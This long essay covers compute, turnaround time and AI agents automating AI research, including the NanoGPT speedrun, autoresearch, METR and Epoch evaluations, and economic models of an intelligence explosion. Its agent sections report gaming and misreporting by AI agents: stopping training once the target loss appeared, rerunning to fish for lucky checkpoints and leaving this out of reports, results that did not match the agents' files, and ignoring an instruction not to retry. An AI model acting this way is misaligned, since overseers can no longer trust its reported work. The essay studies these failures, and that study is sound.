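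Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested some of these methods on a GPT-2-style model with 165 million weights. They found a combined multiplier of about 3.5 for three compute-independent advances: layer normalization (a relative of batch normalization), a way of encoding word positions, and faster attention software. They took the transformer's multiplier, 10 to 50 at large scale, from the literature. Josephson suggests compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains so far.

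That percentage depends heavily on the transformer and designs derived from it, which make up nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team could find. The team also ran no tests across several sizes. Its main example of a smaller advance, multi-query attention, primarily saves memory while a model generates text, so a test of training loss would miss most of the benefit at any size.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of scale. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Results from the literature explained less than another tenfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the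 transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating that trend to the largest models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. According to METR's summary, another large contribution came from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text.

#### Finding an advance can be much cheaper than using it

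Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, the speedrun's hardware, or more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so a fixed limit would exclude more of them over time. Barnett also counted minor adjustments and major redesigns equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

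The transformer fits both Barnett's findings and Gundlach's. Its benefit grew enormously with scale, yet eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do the arithmetic of its inventors' large training run in about two hours. The transformer shows that an advance whose benefit depends on compute can take little compute to discover, although Josephson argues that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

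Researchers can sometimes detect this kind of payoff early by testing at several sizes. Suppose an old design's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.04 as compute C grows, a new design's falls as C^−0.05, and both start level at C = 1. To match the new design, the old one needs C^1.25, so the new design's compute multiplier is

C^1.25 / C = C^0.25

At the smallest size the multiplier is 1, so a single test there would show no gain from the new design. The multiplier rises to 1.8 at 10 times the compute and 3.2 at 100 times, so three small runs can reveal the gain. If the trend holds, the multiplier reaches 100 at 100 million times the compute.

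Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made a similar argument against compute as a bottleneck. He says that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get. Both points can be true. Extrapolation also works only for effects that change smoothly with scale. Researchers could not have predicted from a 124-million-weight model with QK-norm that K2's attention scores would pass 1,000.

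### What transfer does to turnaround time

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which ten would improve its largest model. A small test takes ten minutes and a large one takes ten days. If the small test is good, it might pass nine of the ten useful ideas and 20 of the others. The laboratory can run the small test on all 1,000 ideas in a week on one machine. It then needs 29 large tests, which take ten days if it has enough compute to run them all at once.

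Now suppose the small test also passes 29 ideas but gives no information about large models. On average, those 29 will include only 0.3 of the ten useful ideas. To find nine, the laboratory would have to run about 900 large tests. With enough chips it could run them all in ten days, but a researcher improving an idea step by step would have to wait ten days after each step. Ten steps would take 100 days, compared with less than two hours of running time when the small test is reliable.

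Muon falls between these extremes. The first version came out of runs that lasted seconds or minutes, and larger runs then exposed a few faults, one after another. Its development took many successive experiments at small scale and few at large scale, which makes it close to the best case for short turnaround. A method whose faults appear only in models with hundreds of billions of weights would need many successive trials at that size. Quick small experiments also don't help when they lead a laboratory to wrongly reject an idea, because the laboratory never learns of the mistake.

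### The missing failures

Muon is well known because it worked at scale, so its success doesn't show how often other speedrun methods work at scale. METR warns that the contest's public history contains only the ideas that set records. Failures in large models are even harder to find, because a company that tries a speedrun technique and drops it has little reason to publish the result. Barnett's list also leaves out these failures, since all 36 innovations on it had already been used in a large model.

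A count of ideas that transferred from the speedrun to large models should also exclude those that came from large models. Contestants took logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw predictions can get, from Google's Gemma 2, so its success in the speedrun was a transfer from large to small. Jordan thinks that softcapping and other methods that impose extra structure on a network are unlikely to scale, and Google replaced it with QK-norm in Gemma 3.

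METR's figures imply that contestants had invented about 20 of the record-setting ideas by March 2026. Muon is the only one that METR classes as a widely adopted breakthrough. This rate of one in 20 may be too low, since most of the other ideas were less than 15 months old and companies rarely disclose their training methods. The forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says that many of the 2025 improvements had appeared only in the contest's code, and that some will probably not generalise to larger models. The company Prime Intellect has published logs of about 10,000 speedrun experiments by AI agents, including attempts that set no record, but these experiments are also small.

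Someone could measure the transfer rate by testing each of the 20 inventions at larger sizes and publishing every result. At Karpathy's price of $73 for a run that matches the largest GPT-2, one run per invention would cost about $1,500. At Kimi K2's size, the 20 runs would cost more than $100 million, assuming the same price per chip-hour and H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

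## AI agents that run experiments in short and long loops

Karpathy's nanochat, which had absorbed many of the speedrun's improvements, also became a test of what AI agents can do with very short experiments. In early 2026 he released autoresearch, about 630 lines of code that let an agent improve a small language model overnight with nobody watching. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent reads instructions written by a person and changes the training code. It may alter the network, the optimizer, the batch size or other settings.
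2. The code trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The program scores the model on text it has not seen. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of that text. Lower is better, and scores stay comparable if the agent changes how the text is divided into tokens.
4. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

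A five-minute limit on each run allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Garry's List, in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, calls the fixed time limit the clever part of the design because it lets the agent compare very different changes fairly. A change that helps the model learn more per update but slows each update must still improve the result within five minutes. With this limit, the agent also rejects methods that start slowly but would do better in a longer run.

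The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that the agent tried some 700 changes in about two days and found 20 that helped. Together they cut the time nanochat needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11 percent reduction. Some fixed oversights in the existing code. *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and a group of weights without regularization, which discourages weights from growing too large. Karpathy said he had found none of the changes by hand. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and VibeCodeHQ reports that all of these improvements also helped a 24-layer one. A second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog.

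### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a harder test because human contestants have already found most of the easy gains. By April 2026, four of its records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, though one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

METR (2026) then gave six agents up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on the March record of 85.56 seconds. It reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times and found no real improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, whose claimed gains came from lucky runs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster.

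METR estimates that a human contestant needs about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. On that basis, Opus 4.8 was as cost-effective as a person up to a budget of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. Above those budgets, paying people would have achieved more. These thresholds depend heavily on the estimate of human labour, and would fall to $120 and $160 if a person could gain 1 percent for $1,000. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern, with agents ahead of human experts after two hours of work and behind them after eight.

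METR also reduced the time its agents waited between experiments by giving them four machines and software for running experiments in parallel. In earlier trials, each agent had one machine with eight GPUs. With the new setup, the agents spent money on model use about twice as fast, and METR had the impression that they tried slightly more ambitious ideas. But experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many of them inefficiently. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which were small adjustments to the same few settings.

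Human contestants seem to work differently. Two of the most prolific told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that each had used only $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time across all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Later models did much better on a related task. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training updates instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 updates. The best human claim was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap each selected model's best run had closed after one day and by the end.

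| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the end | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The ranking is approximate because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 updates apart, or 8 percent of the gap. But the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

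None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but they differed in how they handled experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method this way. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe had changed. Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. This kind of search requires a long sequence of experiments that each depend on earlier results, which may be why Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day.

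The agents did worse on a third test, *NanoGPT-Bench*. According to Backlist's summary, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3 percent of human contestants' progress, mostly by tuning settings. Prime Intellect reports that the agents had about 2.7 days to reproduce five months of human work.

### When one attempt takes 9 to 19 hours

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied Karpathy's loop to two book recommendation systems at Amazon. System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books that appeal to the same customers are close together. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. System B sorts books into groups and subgroups, and is scored on how similar the books in each group are.

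| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| Cost per attempt | About 760 times that of System B | A few dollars |
| Attempts | More than 60 | More than 150 |
| Protection against faulty code | A second agent corrects the code before it runs | The software undoes a change after it fails |
| Response when progress stops | A third agent suggests a new direction | A person rewrites the instructions between runs |
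| Best score compared with hand-tuned version | 1.82 times | 2.11 times |

With Karpathy's five-minute runs, a bug wastes five minutes. A bug in System A made a multi-GPU job run on only one GPU for over ten hours. The team first had an agent review the code and describe the problems to the agent that wrote it, but the reviewer's messages were malformed 14 times in a row. They replaced the reviewer with the Code Fixer, an agent that rewrites the code itself. In its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have wasted another ten hours.

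The third agent, the Criticizer, steps in when the best score has risen by less than 8 percent over five attempts. Its most useful advice was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. System A's score then rose from 5.48 percent to 5.98 percent in three attempts, and later to 6.90 percent. An agent working alone had stalled at 4.17 percent. But Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from making more attempts, because the team introduced the helpers one after another during the campaign.

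System A lost 18 percent of its attempts to technical failures. About 35 percent of System B's attempts were unproductive, counting technical failures, repeated tests and trivial changes. System B still lost less running time because its attempts were much shorter. Its 53 unproductive attempts, at 6 to 52 minutes each, total between 5 and 46 hours, whereas System A's 11 failed attempts, at 9 to 19 hours each, total between four and nine days.

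Some of the waste came from repetition. System B's agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this caused overfitting and told it not to try again. Each time, it reasoned that circumstances had changed. The same habit helped in Prime Intellect's speedrun, where Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the recipe had changed. Repeating a failed test makes sense if something relevant has changed and the test is quick. Chandran and colleagues found that their agents did not consider how long a run would take, and proposed a 15-hour run as readily as a 30-minute one.

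Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight engineer-weeks. This includes the time engineers would have spent on System A's failed attempts and on the repeated tests, which is hard to regard as savings. They also list no deduction for the time people spent building and supervising the agents. For comparison, the hand-tuned version of System A had taken four engineer-weeks.

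The agent's most original contribution was a way to place books without purchase data by using their descriptions. During an unrelated experiment, it had noticed that System A covered only about 17 percent of the catalogue because the other books had no such data. Nobody had asked for this work, and it had nothing to do with the score, but the agent could see the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

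### How hundreds of tries can overfit a score

An agent that makes hundreds of attempts will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it tries 700 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting score. The second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps is

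1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

If an agent tests 700 changes that have no effect and the noise follows a normal distribution, its best score will look better than it should by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. Prime Intellect's figures imply that the speedrun's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 per run, so the best of the 700 runs would appear to lower the loss by about 0.004. An agent that relied on single runs would mistake this for a real improvement.

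A strict test reduces the problem but does not remove it. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average loss of eight runs is below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. A recipe that truly averages 3.28 passes about once in a thousand tries. If an agent could submit 700 such recipes, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

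The best protection is to retest the winner on something that played no part in choosing it. Karpathy's 20 changes passed such a test when they made a larger model train faster. Chandran and colleagues evaluated System A's best model on purchases from 11 different dates. Its highest score was 6.90 percent but its average was 6.18 percent, so the average gain over the hand-tuned version was 1.63-fold rather than 1.82-fold.

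Short runs make these checks practical. METR could repeat an 85-second speedrun 40 times in about an hour on one machine. Forty repeats of one System A attempt, run one after another, would take 15 to 32 days. A slow loop therefore gives an agent fewer chances to be misled by a lucky result, but makes such a result much harder to detect.

Repeating a run does not help when the score fails to capture what people want. System B's agent raised its score by dividing the books into ever smaller groups, until many groups contained a single book and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The score was higher in every measurement. The team added limits and further criteria, but none of the 15 runs met all three usability criteria. The agent never checked whether the criteria were compatible, and a person eventually dealt with the conflict by adding a processing step outside the model.

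Agents in the speedrun exploited the score too. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as a check showed the target loss, and GPT-5.5 stopped updating some layers when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both changes as brittle but estimated that he would accept about 70 percent of the agents' ideas. He described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be of little use for other models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post about an image-recognition contest with runs of about two seconds, reports both leading performance and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

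### InnovationEval: looking for a new method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each started from a strong existing method and had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days, to find one that scored higher.

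Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method reached 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

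Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone using such results has to check them all, which adds human time to the last stage of the turnaround.

Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out after it had built the task. Both seemed to have learned about the SDPO paper from their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So a shortage of ideas cannot be the only reason the models fell short. Like weaker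 models in the speedrun, Fable 5.1 rejected a method that works, probably because of an error in its own version.

Having a numerical score doesn't by itself explain when agents do well, because InnovationEval also had one. Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap in one test and gained nothing in the other. The tasks differ in at least two ways that could explain this. In the speedrun, many small, familiar changes add up, while SDPO's gain depended on one less familiar idea. Prime Intellect's software also rejected lucky results automatically, so the agent soon learned which improvements were real. In InnovationEval, the agents could mislead themselves or their readers until people examined the work.

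The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Many capable researchers with the same GPUs would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO. A fairer benchmark would include projects that people abandoned. Owen and Bye present these as early results from a single task and note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

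### When faster GPUs do not help

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that compute was not the bottleneck for AI agents doing research. They gave three agents 13 broad topics in computer science and had each agent write three papers per topic, for a total of 117. The agents were Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5. To test whether faster experiments would improve the agents' work, they repeated the eight topics that needed a GPU on an H100 instead of the slower A6000.

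The problem with the papers was the quality of their experiments. Some tested an idea on one small data set with a single model, and others left out parts of the planned experiment. Reported results did not match the agent's files in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

Kimi Code spent an average of 4.1 hours on each paper, compared with 13 hours for Claude Code. Kimi Code did not use all the time it had for experiments. A chip that halves the running time of experiments does not help an agent that stops early or invents its results.

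An automatic reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a major conference. When reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85. An agent that used the first reviewer's scores as feedback in a fast loop could learn to write more convincing papers without doing better experiments.

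These models, like the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models that Amazon used, are older than those in InnovationEval, so newer agents might make better use of a fast chip. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a later study that found similar weaknesses with Opus 4.8. An agent had six days and $3,000 to work on each of two research questions taken from two recent papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network.

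Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the agent ran hundreds of experiments within days and handled the engineering well, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early and did not revisit it when its method failed. It kept narrowing its claims until little was left of them, and it finished with much of its time and computing budget unused. Other researchers told Nature, whose article Huxiu republished, that tighter control over the agent could fix some of these problems. The team also did a separate run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to R&D World.

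Shorter turnaround helps these agents most when a quick test can reliably tell them whether a change worked. In open-ended research, somebody first has to design that test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest measurements of this work. The models continued to improve quickly on tasks that software can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that could design good tests could turn more research questions into loops like Karpathy's, and would gain much more from fast experiments.

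## A thought experiment about slow and fast companies, and what economic models add

Tests of agents on single tasks don't show how much faster a whole company would progress if AI did all of its research. No company has done this, so forecasters rely on analogies and economic models. They disagree mostly about how much extra labour helps when compute stays fixed and experiments still take time. The 2025 forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks the reverse question: how much would progress slow if a company had fewer researchers and they worked more slowly?

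### Three companies with the same total compute

The post describes three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute. An H100-year is the work one H100 chip does in a year. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
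| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company today | A leading AI company that has hired fast | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Researcher-years of work | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| H100-years per researcher-year | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and SlowCorp represents one whose staff think 50 times more slowly. In real time, all three companies would have one year and 10 million chips. The post expresses differences in thinking speed as differences in available time, which are easier to imagine.

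The argument has three steps:

1. SlowCorp would achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the year, which makes NormalCorp at least ten times faster.
2. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large. Researchers again get 50 times more time, their number grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, and their quality rises.
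3. AutomatedCorp should therefore make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. The post's best guess is 20 times.

Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast has to believe either that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or that gaining labour helps much less than losing it hurts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-sentence version of the argument, which is that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

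The post makes some generous assumptions about AutomatedCorp. Each of its AI researchers needs only about ten H100s, so all 200,000 use a fifth of the company's 10 million real chips. They also think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, which Sutskever doubted that copies of one model would do.

### Does gaining labour help as much as losing it hurts?

The post corrects for some differences between the two changes. Large teams duplicate work, so it assumes that progress grows as headcount to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, but only to the power 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold and 50-fold increases then each multiply progress by about three. People also need time to get started, which makes a week awkwardly short, and readers can allow for this by giving SlowCorp two weeks.

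Another possible asymmetry comes from how companies spend money. NormalCorp has presumably balanced its budget so that an extra dollar for chips helps about as much as an extra dollar for salaries. The post's analogy is a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times the usual amount. According to the post, the comparison probably doesn't matter much for AI, because the compute used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and extra compute still helps.

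The post's most general defence of symmetry involves aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have similar computers. If they asked whether faster researchers would help, sceptics among them could answer that compute was the limit. The sceptics would be wrong, since human companies do much better. Unless people can show that their position is special, they should expect a similar gain from the next increase in speed.

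The human position may be special because of the wait for experiments. In the analogy, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single run with 50,000 chips. A real company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the chips can share the work efficiently. The post tells readers to ignore this advantage of AutomatedCorp's but doesn't estimate how much of the 20-fold speed-up would remain without it.

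The ten-day research cycle used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law has four days of human work and six days of training. SlowCorp's staff would take 200 days to do those four days of work, and AutomatedCorp's agents would take about two hours. The table shows how long the full cycle takes in real time with a six-day training run and with a one-hour run.

| Length of training run | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
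|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 206 days | 10 days | 6.1 days |
| 1 hour | 200 days | 4 days | 2.9 hours |

With six-day runs, NormalCorp completes cycles 21 times faster than SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 1.6 times faster than NormalCorp. With one-hour runs, the factors are 50 and 33, so the symmetry nearly holds.

The aliens could have discovered this difference by timing their own work. Training would take up 3 percent of their cycle, compared with 60 percent of NormalCorp's. According to the post, this kind of analysis could break the symmetry, but it is doubtful that anyone could do it reliably. Most of the employees Forethought interviewed named running time as their main constraint, which suggests that real companies are closer to the six-day row for much of their work. However, the table only counts cycles, and the number of discoveries could differ. Agents with 50 times longer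 to think might choose better experiments, or find a one-hour run that answers the same question as a six-day one.

### How economists write the question

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. Let K be experiment compute, L the amount of research labour and Y the pace of algorithmic progress. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

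Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. If α is 0.5, each tenfold increase in labour makes progress √10, or about 3.2, times faster, with no upper limit.

The constant-elasticity function, usually called CES, also covers cases where extra labour stops helping:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

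This elasticity measures how readily a company can replace one input with the other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use 2 percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, CES becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one alone adds no output. A bicycle factory, for example, needs two wheels for every frame.

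The next table starts from K = L = 1 with α = 0.5 and keeps compute fixed. Each entry is the factor by which progress speeds up.

| How easily labour replaces compute | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| With some difficulty | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| With more difficulty | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
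| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the last row, the results for ten times the labour differ by less than a factor of two. With 1,000 times the labour they differ by a factor of almost 70. A company could therefore observe the effects of a modest increase in labour for years and still be unable to predict the effects of a huge one.

The CES model also quantifies the wheat comparison. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), a hundredfold cut in labour makes progress ten times slower, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times faster. If σ is 0.71, the cut makes progress about 26 times slower, but the increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. The inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp is therefore strong if σ is at least 1, but weak if σ is much lower and companies have already balanced their spending.

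Forethought's five interviewees gave guesses on the lower side, saying that 900 times more labour would speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 20. With α at 0.5, those answers correspond to σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, so even the most optimistic answer implies that compute and labour are complements.

Neither function contains turnaround time. Two laboratories with the same K and L get the same Y, even if one waits an hour for each result and the other a month. Long waits can enter the formula only by making labour a poorer substitute for compute and so lowering σ.

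### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI that improves its own algorithms could set off explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

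dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here θ is a constant, F is the CES function, and λ allows for duplicated work among many researchers. Each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if φ is below 1.

When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, an unchanging team of humans would also eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible.

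σ was estimated by comparing research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. As compute became cheaper relative to labour, companies bought more of it for each employee, and σ measures how strongly they responded. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

That calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs. The number of such experiments is

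E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for lessons from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Chips became cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In this version σ came out at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that unlimited labour would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

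The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The figures for research compute are the weakest in the data. Whitfill and Wu had one report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, so they assumed that ratio for every company and year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Research compute also has no variation left once the second calculation controls for training compute, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcounts moved with prices. An estimate near zero is therefore very weak evidence that companies cannot replace large experiments with labour. An error in the ratio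 would not matter if the error stayed the same over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggests better ways to measure σ. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, or do the same more cheaply with AI labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either alone, the inputs are probably complements. None of these tests varies the wait for results, but a company could easily add that by giving some teams their results at once and other teams the same results a week later.

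Newer models have not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work.

### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, answered the general argument about compute a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. Critics at Epoch AI had taken a σ of 0.7 from research on American manufacturing, and that value caps the speed-up at about sixfold. Davidson objected that such studies usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey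 that asked eight AI researchers to imagine that every colleague was as good as the best one. Their median guess was that progress would become six times faster.

Davidson also argues that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory may take decades to do this, but fast AI researchers might take days or weeks. They could stop unpromising runs early, work on improvements that need little compute, or extrapolate from smaller models, and only one of these approaches has to work. His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32-fold or higher.

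That guess rests partly on his view that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, which he formed by talking to researchers and listing what they could do with abundant labour. Someone who finds a low ceiling plausible can run the same argument in reverse, as he concedes. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods.)

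It is harder to say whether better algorithms also allow more experiments. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. If researchers must experiment near the frontier, however, this gain disappears, because better algorithms raise the capability of the largest runs just as much. His reply, mentioned earlier, is that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though near-frontier experiments have become scarcer. But that record comes from a period when hardware was growing. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth acknowledge that researchers may have been picking easy improvements at each new scale; with fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to provide them.

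The discussion below the post about slow companies includes a way around the problem. AutomatedCorp could build a smaller model, trained with about 10^25 operations, and run many experiments near that size. It would use perhaps a thousand times less training compute, a loss that one participant equated to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the smaller size went 20 times faster, the company would make up the loss within about three months. A critic in the discussion agreed that this was plausible, but doubted that people could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which suggests that a company that chooses too small a model may make fast progress on the wrong problems.

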